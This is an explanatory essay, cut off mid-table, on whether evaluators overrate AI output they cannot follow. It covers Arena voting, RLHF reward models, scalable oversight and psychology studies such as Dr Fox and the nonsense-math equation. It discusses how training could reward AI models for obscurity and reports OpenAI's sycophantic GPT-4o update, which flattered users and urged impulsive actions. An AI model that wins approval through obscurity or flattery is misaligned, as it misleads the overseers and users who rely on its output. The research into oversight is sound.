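# When evaluators mistake incomprehensible AI output for competence

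## How AI output is judged, and why being hard to follow could matter

Developers judge their AI systems partly by tests with known answers and partly by relying on evaluators, the people or other AI models that score, compare or approve a system's output. Evaluators' judgments also guide training, so a system drifts towards whatever its evaluators prefer. Relying on evaluators works only if they can tell good work from bad, but AI systems now produce proofs, code and specialist analysis that the person judging often cannot follow. That person may mark the output down as unreadable, or may take their own confusion as a sign that the work is too advanced for them and rate it higher. An *obscurity effect* is a rise in judged quality or ability caused by content that the evaluator cannot follow. If evaluators are prone to it, a system can win approval by being obscure, and training will make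 it more so.

### Ratings, rankings and training

Most judgments of AI output are a choice between two outputs, a score for a single output, or a yes-or-no verdict.

The public website Arena ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, and two randomly assigned models answer side by side without names. The user then votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026). The site reveals the names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes from anonymous comparisons count towards the ranking. The platform was originally called Chatbot Arena, and it had gathered over 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in 2024.

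To turn votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess. Each AI model gets one number, $R$, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their numbers. On the chess scale:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

*DSArena* (2026) ranks models on data-science reports from 2,038 human votes. Claude Opus 5 finished 133 points ahead of the runner-up, which means it has about a 68% chance of winning a vote between the two.

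Collecting more votes reduces random error but not a bias that voters share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models are equally good and that 60% of voters understand the answers and split evenly. The other 40% cannot follow the answers and pick the more obscure model six times out of ten. The obscure model then wins 54% of the votes, and its rating settles about 28 points above its rival's, however many people vote. Arena can correct for features of style by adding them to its statistical model, but this works only for features that can be measured in the text, and votes don't record whether the voter understood the answers.

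Some raters score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5. Developers often give this job to a *model judge*, a language model that scores other models' output. Model judges can also vote on pairs of answers. *DSArena* had three of them vote on 500 of the pairs that people had judged. It looked separately at pairs in which one report had better figures and the other was more correct. These pairs are the informative ones because a judge who goes by appearance will disagree about them with one who goes by content.

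Approval is the crudest form: a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, or an engineer's acceptance of a code change.

Training draws on the same raw material. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method of that name (RLHF for short) into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a *reward model* to predict them. In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that highly rated answers become more likely. The standard reward model is Bradley–Terry again. It assigns each answer a number $r$, and training minimises

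$$-\log \sigma\,(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\sigma$ turns the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Truth does not appear in the formula. If raters prefer answers they cannot follow, the reward model learns to give such answers high numbers, and the language model learns to write them.

RLHF is only one part of current training. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where a program can check the result, so no rater is there to be confused. For other tasks, Lambert says preference data works so well because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That is plausible for a recipe or a cover letter, but false for someone comparing two rival proofs who can read neither.

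In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because tests with a small number of users had looked good. It had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI thinks the new signal was one of several changes that combined to cause the problem. Flattery is a different fault from obscurity, but training could reinforce obscurity in the same way if users reward it because it resembles merit. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues more generally that preference votes in rankings like Arena's favour perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain factual correctness.

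### Work beyond the evaluator's ability

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers the proposed solutions, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

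Bowman and colleagues used a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, to study the problem on ordinary models. Researchers pick a task at which a model beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. Non-experts must then get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result at the end. A first trial used two multiple-choice tests, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants who could question an unreliable chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The trial was small, with 100 questions and four people per test, after the researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert.

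Once a system outperforms the best specialists, no one can reliably grade its work. A professor of number theory evaluating a superhuman proof is then in the same position as those participants. The professor can ask questions, look for contradictions and weigh how convincing the answers sound, but no one can say afterwards whether the verdict was right. Experts will still judge better than laypeople, but they too will be non-experts in the sense that they lack some skill or knowledge that a reliable judgment needs.

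Evaluators can find themselves judging AI work as non-experts long before it exceeds human understanding. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of work threatens to overwhelm reviewers first. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An engineer who would need a day to understand a change, but has only five minutes to review it, has to judge it as a non-expert would.

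### Four properties that can come apart

People can understand a piece of work without knowing whether it is right, or the reverse. Bodkin and colleagues link the two when they call approval without comprehension meaningless. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also links them when it describes the hard cases for oversight as tasks "too complex for direct human understanding and verification".

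An output is *hard to follow* when the evaluator cannot work out what it says or how its steps connect. It is *hard to check* when the evaluator cannot tell whether it is correct, even if every sentence is clear. In one of the two tests that Bowman and colleagues used, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. If the chatbot told them, say, that the captain had hidden the letter, they would understand the claim but have no time to find out whether it was true.

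The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is hard to follow, but computers have verified it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Alpöge's short outline of the argument did not help specialists, one of whom said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

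*Fluency* is how easy a text feels to read, a surface property distinct from how well the reader understands it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns of AI-written proofs so polished that the routine steps and the difficult ones look equally easy to digest. A human author usually leaves traces of struggle at the hard places, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. Without them, a reader can finish the proof and be unable to say why the argument works. A fluent text can therefore be hard to follow, which makes experiments harder to interpret because they may alter fluency or meaning. Replacing short words with long ones changes the fluency but not the meaning, while inserting a meaningless sentence into a smooth abstract disrupts the meaning and leaves the fluency roughly the same.

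An output has *authority* when people would find it persuasive because of its source, whatever it said. The source might have a famous name, a company's reputation, or a run of earlier successes. Arena hides model names to remove this cue. Formal verification removes the need for authority because, as Tao observes, the correctness of a verified proof does not depend on its author's reputation or diligence. In practice, most people who accept the Riemann proof have never run a checker and still rely on the authority of the Lean community, although anyone with enough computing power can repeat the community's check.

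Readers may admire output they cannot grasp, a tendency that the anthropologist Dan Sperber named the guru effect. They may instead mark down output that is hard to read because, according to the theory of processing fluency, people use ease of reading as a cue to truth, quality and the writer's ability.

### When incomprehension is evidence of depth

Admiring what one cannot follow sounds like a plain error, and sometimes it is a sound inference. Advanced work really is harder to follow than elementary work, so a reader who gets lost has learned something about the text. What they have learned depends on how often shallow work would have lost them as well. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

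$$P(\text{deep} \mid \text{lost}) = \frac{P(\text{lost} \mid \text{deep})\,P(\text{deep})}{P(\text{lost} \mid \text{deep})\,P(\text{deep}) + P(\text{lost} \mid \text{shallow})\,P(\text{shallow})}$$

Take a reader who starts out thinking that 20% of the work in some field is deep. (All the numbers here are invented.) Suppose readers fail to follow 90% of deep work and 30% of shallow work. Of 100 pieces, 20 are deep and lose the reader 18 times; 80 are shallow and lose the reader 24 times. So 18 of the 42 baffling pieces are deep, and getting lost has raised the probability of depth from 20% to about 43%. Other rates of getting lost give other answers:

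| Lost by deep work | Lost by shallow work | Chance of depth if the reader is lost | Chance of depth if the reader can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 95% | 14% | 67% |

In the second row, a reader's confusion is no evidence either way about the text's depth. In the third, shallow work is more opaque than deep work, so a reader who is lost should think less of the text. The contrast is sharper in the last column, where a reader in the first row has reason to be suspicious of anything they understand, while a reader in the third row has no better sign of depth than clarity.

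Which row is accurate depends on how easy it is to produce opaque text. Where a person needs years of training to write passable specialist prose, few people with nothing to say can produce it, and the first row is reasonably accurate. A language model can easily write in almost any specialist register, whether or not there is an idea behind the text, which raises the figure for shallow work towards the one in the second row. The third row becomes likely if capable systems produce clear explanations and weak ones get better ratings when their output is hard to follow. Evaluators also affect these figures. If raters act as though the first row holds and reward output that baffles them, RLHF will make shallow output more baffling, and the first row will become less accurate.

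The starting figure of 20% can also change. Someone who knows that a model has solved many hard problems might start at 70%. If shallow work is as hard to follow as deep work, they should still be at 70% after failing to follow the next answer. That high rating comes entirely from the model's record. To find an obscurity effect, an experimenter has to hold the source and its reputation fixed and vary only how hard the content is to follow.

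## The Dr Fox lecture and the nonsense equation

The most famous study of how people rate nonsense had no such controls. In 1970, some American university teachers on a course about teaching in the health professions heard a lecture titled "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The organisers introduced the speaker, an actor, as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on the application of mathematics to human behaviour. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, who described the hoax in *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), had taken a popular science article on game theory and filled it with contradictions, invented terms and faulty reasoning. The actor delivered it with jokes, lively gestures and references to unrelated topics. He spoke for an hour and took questions for another half hour.

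The researchers filmed this lecture and showed the recording to two more groups, according to Strømsø (2016) in *Forførende entusiasme*, a review of forty years of work on Fox. The three audiences totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and administrators, who gave very favourable answers to a short questionnaire. Armstrong (1980) reports in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* that they found the lecture clear and stimulating, and that none of them recognised it as nonsense.

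Naftulin and colleagues concluded that a charming speaker can give people the illusion of having learned something. But they had no comparison group that heard the same actor give a sensible lecture, so the study can't show whether or how the nonsense affected the ratings. They also didn't test the audiences or ask them directly whether they had learned anything.

### Separating delivery from content

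John Ware, one of the three, then ran a controlled experiment with Reed Williams, described in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974). They brought back the same actor to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The fullest version made 26 teaching points, the middle one 14 and the thinnest four. They replaced the points they cut with unrelated stories, previews of the lecture and circular discussion. The actor gave each version twice, once with warmth and humour and once flatly. The researchers randomly divided 207 students into six groups and showed each group one video, without introducing the lecturer. The students rated the lecture on an 18-item questionnaire and took a 26-item multiple-choice test.

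| Delivery | Teaching points | Mean rating | Mean test score (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, cutting 22 of the lecture's 26 content points lowered the lecturer's rating by about four points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the delivery was flat, the same cut lowered the rating by 14 points. Lively delivery also raised test scores, though Ware and Williams acknowledge that it may have made students try harder on the test without teaching them more.

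If an obscurity effect had influenced the students, ratings should have risen as the lectures lost content. Instead, they stayed level when the delivery was lively and fell when it was dull. This isn't quite a fair test, because the low-content lectures were more padded than confusing, and students could still follow a pointless anecdote.

Later work suggested that delivery mattered even more for ratings than it had first appeared, but less for judgments of substance. Marsh and Ware reanalysed the data in 1982 and found that the questionnaire measured at least five different things. According to Strømsø's summary, the lecturer's liveliness affected how enthusiastic students thought he was, while the content affected how knowledgeable they thought he was. Among students who expected money for correct test answers, however, only the content made a difference. A 1982 meta-analysis of 12 Fox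 experiments found that delivery had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, and that the reverse was true of content.

Forty years after the original, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the 1970 recording to several groups of students and tried to eliminate the favourable ratings. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, they left out the introduction of Fox as a world expert and replaced the yes-or-no answers with six-point scales. They also turned the questions from positive to negative, in case students were agreeing with whatever they read, and warned some students about that tendency. The students still liked Fox, but when asked whether they had learned anything, most said no.

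Peer and Babad went too far in concluding that they had ruled out "educational seduction", since Strømsø points out that about 30% of their students reported learning something. Members of one group that had studied game theory called the content meaningless in interviews but still rated Fox as committed and entertaining.

Those two judgments are compatible, which is the main reason the Fox lecture is weak evidence for an obscurity effect. The original questionnaire asked, for example, whether the speaker seemed interested in the subject and presented it in an interesting way, and someone who answered yes was right. High ratings could have come from the lecture's obscurity, its fluent delivery or the authority that the introduction gave the speaker. Peer and Babad's students gave high ratings without the introduction, so authority was not necessary, and fluent delivery is enough to explain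 their ratings. Carpenter et al., in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, likewise found that fluent delivery raised ratings of instructors without necessarily improving learning.

Armstrong tested the idea with written text instead of an actor. His "Dr. Fox hypothesis" was that readers who get an unintelligible text from a legitimate source in their own field will think its author more competent, partly to justify the time they have spent on it. Armstrong first compared ten management journals and found that those that were harder to read tended to have more prestige among 20 academics (a correlation of 0.67). Prestigious journals may cover harder topics, so he also rewrote the conclusions of four published papers to be easier or harder to read, keeping the content the same, and asked 32 management professors to rate the competence of the research from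 1 to 7.

The professors gave the easy versions lower marks. For the two papers that came in three versions, the averages were 3.45 for the easy text, 4.1 for the original and 3.85 for the difficult one, so making the original harder to read did not raise its marks. The easy versions were also far simpler than anything in the journals, so the professors may have marked them down because they did not look like research papers. Because the content stayed the same, Armstrong's experiment tested the effect of fluency and does not show how readers respond to a passage that has no meaning.

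### An equation that did not belong

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, put such a passage into otherwise clear text. After moving from pure mathematics to the social sciences, Eriksson had come to suspect that researchers there sometimes used mathematics to make a paper look impressive. Eriksson predicted that people from the humanities and social sciences would give credit for meaningless mathematics, while people from mathematics, science and technology would not.

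Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, paying each 50 cents for about five minutes' work. All said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research. He told them that conference organisers often have to choose the best research from short abstracts, then gave them two to read. Both abstracts came from well-cited papers in very good journals. One was about food-sharing among the Meriam, who fish and hunt turtles in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white Americans.

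One abstract ended with an extra sentence, which stated that "a mathematical model" had been developed "to describe sequential effects" and gave this equation:

$$T_{PP} = T_0 - fT_0d_f^2 - fT_Pd_f$$

Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Half the participants saw the sentence after the food-sharing abstract and half after the one about criminal records. Everyone rated the quality of both pieces of research from 0 to 100.

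The measure of interest is each person's rating of the abstract with the equation minus their rating of the other one. Swapping the position of the equation removes any general preference for one of the papers. Write $q_F$ and $q_C$ for the average ratings that the food-sharing and criminal-record abstracts would get without the equation, and $m$ for the boost that the equation gives. Averaging the two halves of the sample leaves only the boost:

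$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(q_F + m - q_C) + (q_C + m - q_F)\big] = m$$

Across all 200 people the boost was 4.7 points. It differed by field, and the means and standard deviations that Eriksson gives yield the 95% confidence intervals in the last column:

| Field of degree | People | Average boost | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
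| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 16.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 21.2 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 21.0 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The row for medicine covers only 16 people, and its interval includes both zero and the 6.6 points of the humanities and social science group, so medical graduates may have been unaffected or as susceptible as that group. Published descriptions have caused confusion on this point. Eriksson's abstract puts medical graduates with the scientists, as people among whom the effect "was not found", which is easy to misread as meaning they were immune. Plus Magazine, in a popular account, says that people from mathematics, science and technology "weren't fooled" and that people from other areas were, which would put medical graduates among those fooled.

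The average effect is small compared with the standard deviation of 21 points, which means that many people preferred the abstract without the equation, often by a wide margin. This is expected when people compare two different papers. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 59% of people would rank the abstract with the equation first, compared with 50% if the equation had no effect. That difference would be hard to see in any one person's judgment, but under Arena's ranking formula, a 59% share of the votes gives a lead of about 63 points.

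Experience reading research did not reduce the boost, which was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. This counts against the idea that the participants were naive about academic writing and would have learned better with exposure.

Eriksson thinks mathematical skill probably protects people from being impressed by a meaningless equation, but the experiment did not measure that skill. People who choose physics may differ from people who choose education in many other ways, such as how sceptical they are or whether they see equations too often to be impressed by them. The scientists' result is also only partly reassuring, because they gave the abstract no extra credit for the meaningless sentence but, on average, hardly marked it down either.

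Someone who skips the equation still reads that the researchers developed a mathematical model, which sounds like additional work, and may give them credit for it. That is a reasonable inference for a reader who assumes that published abstracts do not contain random equations. The boost therefore does not have to come from awe at the incomprehensible, the guru effect that Eriksson mentions as one possibility. Still, readers could notice the mismatch without knowing any algebra, because "sequential effects" have nothing to do with turtle hunting.

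The extra sentence also made the abstract longer, and length alone can raise ratings. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, a randomised trial, 458 conference reviewers and senior reviewers judged the quality of reviews, some of which had been lengthened without adding anything useful. The longer versions averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Length can't easily explain why ratings differed between fields in Eriksson's study, unless the scientists liked the longer abstract as much as everyone else did and then deducted marks for the nonsense. A third version, with an extra sentence of plain but irrelevant prose, would have separated the effect of length from that of the mathematics.

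Searches of PubMed and the wider web found no direct replication of Eriksson's experiment, so the figures for each field rest on a single sample. The most similar studies test something other than a nonsense equation. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, for example, compared abstracts that made causal claims with abstracts that used statistical language and left it unclear whether one thing caused another. Participants rated the ambiguous abstracts 0.34 to 0.53 points higher in quality on a five-point scale. But they may have been rewarding caution about causes, which is often a mark of good research.

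### Irrelevant neuroscience

Researchers have repeated a similar experiment many times with neuroscience instead of mathematics. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues published the original in 2008 as *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They described psychological findings to people, gave an explanation for each and asked how satisfying it was, from −3 to +3. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who doesn't know the fact. The bad one merely restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Half of the explanations also contained a logically irrelevant remark about the brain, in this case that scans had traced the curse to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

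The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. The brain remark raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the remark.

Like Eriksson's abstracts, the explanations with irrelevant content were longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, controlled for length by writing long and short versions of each kind. Among 322 people, explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Length and neuroscience each raised the average by about the same amount, and neither effect explained the other.

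In their second experiment, 255 people chose between two explanations side by side, much as Arena's users choose between two answers. They could generally pick the good one, but they failed when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

The third experiment is the most relevant to obscurity. In it, 159 people read explanations that contained either technical terms from neuroscience or simple references to the brain, and their ratings did not differ. If readers had been admiring what they could not understand, they should have rated the technical version higher. They seem to have liked the idea that the brain was involved, which was easy to follow, but they could not check whether it explained anything.

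Researchers still disagree about why neuroscience makes explanations more persuasive. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Man Without Qualities' *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), repeated the original experiment and concluded that the field's prestige does not easily account for the effect. They suggest that laypeople regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. Another proposal is that people like any explanation that refers to a more basic level, as when biology appeals to chemistry. In support of this, a 2016 experiment by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found that irrelevant information of this kind raised the ratings of explanations in several sciences.

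The effect of neuroscience text is well supported. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants found a mild but clear effect (cited in Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024, *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*). It was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they judged how convincing something was. This resembles the response of the students who enjoyed Fox without believing that they had learned. The evidence is weak for a related claim, that pictures of brains make research more believable. Michael et al. (2013) combined the original data with ten experiments of their own and found that a brain image had little or no influence on whether people agreed with an article.

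### Which experts resist

Väth and colleagues also ran two studies of their own. In the first, 887 German biology and biochemistry undergraduates, taught between 2008 and 2022, each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to +2. Here the brain remark lowered the average rating for the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and left the average for the bad one near zero. The results varied a great deal from year to year, and a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students had taken part.

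The second study was online and covered all 18 of the original findings. Its 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The brain remark raised ratings among those with less expertise, and the boost shrank as expertise grew. In the fitted model, the boost disappears between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. Beyond that point the remark lowered ratings. Ratings also differed between findings about as much as they did between good and bad explanations. Eriksson used one equation and two abstracts, so a different equation might have given a noticeably different result.

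In all of these studies, the people who weren't swayed by the irrelevant material knew the field it came from. Students of game theory saw through Fox, neuroscientists gave no credit for the brain remark, and people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology gave none for the equation. Knowing the subject of the text was apparently not enough. Eriksson's two abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, but graduates in humanities and social science, who were closest to those subjects, still rated the abstracts 6.6 points higher with the equation. The same could happen to a specialist who judges AI output, because a language model can use methods from any field. An epidemiologist who reviews its analysis of an outbreak may have only a layperson's knowledge of the mathematics in it.

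Relevant expertise may stop people from giving explanations extra credit for irrelevant material without making them better at telling good explanations from empty ones. Väth and colleagues expected experts to be better at this than others, but found no clear evidence that they were. Some participants with years of academic work in neuroscience gave two or three points, out of a maximum of three, to explanations that only repeated the finding. In an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues, experts did rate good explanations higher, at 1.53 on average versus −0.66 for bad ones, though their ratings also varied widely.

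## Needlessly long words and judgments of the writer's intelligence

Eriksson's equation and the remarks about the brain were irrelevant additions to the text around them. Other psychologists have made a text harder to read without changing its content, by using longer words or an awkward font. Readers often think less of the writer as a result, which is the opposite of an obscurity effect. In some experiments, though, they think more of the writer. Their judgment seems to depend on what they think the difficulty indicates.

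### What people infer from difficulty

A text can be easier or harder to take in because of its font, the complexity of its message, the reader's knowledge or even lack of sleep, according to a review of research on processing fluency (Schwarz et al., 2021). These factors all produce much the same feeling, and people are more sensitive to the feeling than to its source, so they tend to attribute it to whatever they are judging. In an experiment by Song and Schwarz, people who read a recipe or an exercise routine in an awkward font expected the activity itself to be slower and more complicated, and were less willing to try it.

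Reading something easy is mildly pleasant, and some of that pleasure carries over to the text. But people also interpret the feeling of ease using informal beliefs about how minds work, which psychologists call lay theories. *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) describes an experiment in which people recalled either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. When the researchers suggested that memories are hard to retrieve if nothing bad has happened, people who struggled to recall twelve events judged their childhoods happier than people who easily recalled four. When the researchers suggested that difficulty points to something bad, the result reversed. Readers can also apply different theories to a text. According to Winkielman and colleagues, someone who finds it easy may conclude that the author is a skilled writer or a simpleton.

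People *discount* a feeling of difficulty, meaning they stop using it as evidence, when they notice that its cause is irrelevant to their judgment. A reader who realises that the font makes a text hard to read no longer judges the text more harshly because of that difficulty.

Schwarz et al. add that people respond more to changes in ease than to steady ease. Experiments that show each person both easy and hard material therefore tend to find larger effects than experiments that show each person only one kind. Arena's side-by-side comparisons expose users to such changes. People also rely more on ease when they are short of time or attention, and less when they feel watched.

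### Oppenheimer's five experiments

When Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86% admitted that they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. This strategy might work because large vocabularies go with high intelligence, and because a reader who assumes that writers put things as simply as they can will take complicated wording as a sign of complicated ideas. Oppenheimer tested whether it does in five small experiments, all with Stanford undergraduates.

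The first experiment used excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature. For the most complex version, Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. "I want to understand what the novel has meant" became "I desire to comprehend what the narrative has represented". A moderately complex version replaced only every third such word. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 7. Ratings for rejections were counted as negative. The originals averaged 0.67, the moderately complex versions −0.17 and the most complex −2.1. Oppenheimer found no reliable sign that the effect depended on the quality of the original essay.

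Swapping words by a mechanical rule also produces bad English, such as "I anticipate to go", and students may have rejected the applicants for that. Oppenheimer therefore used two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, which had the same content and whose wording he had not changed. Thirty-nine students read one or the other and rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. Half knew the author was Descartes, and the rest thought the passage was anonymous.

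| Author named | Simpler translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Descartes's name added between 1.6 and 1.8 points, about twice as much as the simpler translation did. Readers who saw his name didn't take the harder wording as a sign of genius, as they might have if people are impressed by obscurity from a great mind. The experiment's weakness is that the complex translation is also clumsy, so students may have been reacting to a poor translator.

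The third experiment dealt with both problems by making a difficult text simpler. From 25 sociology dissertation abstracts, Oppenheimer picked the one with the highest proportion of long words and replaced words of nine or more letters with short synonyms. The replacement was as mechanical as before, and changed "institutional development" to "societal advance". The 85 participants rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original, which suggests that mechanical replacement was not what lowered the ratings of the essays.

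The last two experiments did not change the wording. In one, 51 students read the best of the admission essays in either Times New Roman or italicized Juice ITC, a decorative font. Oppenheimer printed the instructions in the same font as the essay so that students would not think the applicant had chosen it. Students who read the decorative font still rated the applicant as less intelligent, at 4.04 compared with 4.50.

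In the other experiment, 27 students read an essay that was either printed normally or faint and streaky because the printer was low on toner. This time the harder text got the higher ratings. Students rated its author's intelligence at 5.0, against 4.0 for the clean copy, and the admission score was 2.0, against −1.8. Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers could easily see why the faint page was hard to read, so they discounted the difficulty and overcorrected, giving the applicant more credit than if the page had been clear. This explanation does not fit the font experiment well. Oppenheimer interviewed five of those students, who understood that the experimenter had chosen the font, yet the group as a whole did not discount the difficulty it caused. Perhaps they knew where the font came from but didn't notice that it was slowing them down.

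Oppenheimer calls the overall effect "extremely robust", but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. Researchers usually want a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The paper reports that all five experiments met this standard, but the test statistics it prints for the first two correspond to about 9% and 6%. The third is almost exactly 5%, and the font experiment meets the standard only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the other direction. A test for a steady decline across the first experiment's three versions does give a figure just under 5%, and four results that agree are more convincing than any one of them. But results this consistently close to the threshold are what we would expect to see if weaker ones had gone unpublished, and searches found no direct replication.

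The evidence that a feeling of difficulty caused the lower ratings is also uneven. Oppenheimer asked students how hard the passage was to understand and checked whether their answers accounted for the link between complexity and ratings. In the first experiment, controlling for their answers shrank the correlation from −0.24 to −0.14. With the dissertation abstract, it shrank only from −0.21 to −0.20.

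Armstrong's management professors had done the opposite and marked down the easier versions of papers in their own field. Oppenheimer anticipated this difference between experts and students, because experts find their field's jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. However, *Modeling Professionalism in Expert Questioning through Linguistic Differentiation* (2025) found that the questions people rated as more professional tended to be shorter and more readable. The plainer wording may not have caused the higher ratings, since better questioners may also write more clearly.

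### When difficulty raises ratings

Galak and Nelson proposed in 2011 that readers accept difficulty in a text that is meant to inform them. In three studies, they made text feel harder to read by using awkward fonts and by manipulating readers' facial expressions, since frowning makes a task seem harder. According to their abstract, which appears in Kitchen Table Math's *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013), people judged hard-to-read text to be better when they thought its source aimed to inform than when they thought it aimed to entertain. Because this compares difficult text from two kinds of source, it is more direct evidence that readers' expectations matter than that readers generally rate difficult text above easy text.

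Thompson and Ince (2013) studied people who were considering paying someone to do a job. When a service was described in a hard-to-read font, participants thought the task more demanding, the provider more skilled and the service more valuable. Schwarz et al. note that this can backfire if the provider then fails to meet the raised expectations. In Virginia Tech's account of the research, *Making information hard to read can have benefits* (2013), Ince says that difficulty helped only when people already believed the provider was competent.

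If that condition were enough, the harder translation should have made Descartes seem more intelligent, because the students who knew his name already thought him brilliant. The two experiments differ in what readers could blame for the difficulty. A customer who struggles with a description of tax preparation can conclude that the work itself is difficult, which makes the accountant look better, but a student who struggles with a paragraph and is then asked about its author can blame only the author.

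Readers of AI output can draw either conclusion. A user will probably blame the chatbot if it explains a mortgage badly, but may well blame the mathematics if they get lost in its proof. In the second case, the model's reputation also matters if Thompson and Ince's condition applies to machines as well as service providers, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

### Cleverer but less trustworthy

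*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared AI-written and human-written summaries of real research. The journal *PNAS* asks scientists to write a short statement of their paper's significance for readers outside the field. Markowitz gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the papers' abstracts and similar instructions, and its summaries used common words more often and were more readable than the scientists'. For two experiments, he chose pairs of summaries that differed most in their use of common words. American participants read a mix of both kinds, without being told which was which, and rated the scientist behind each summary from 1 to 7.

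| Rating of the scientist | First experiment: simple (AI) | First experiment: complex (human) | Second experiment: simple (AI) | Second experiment: complex (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |
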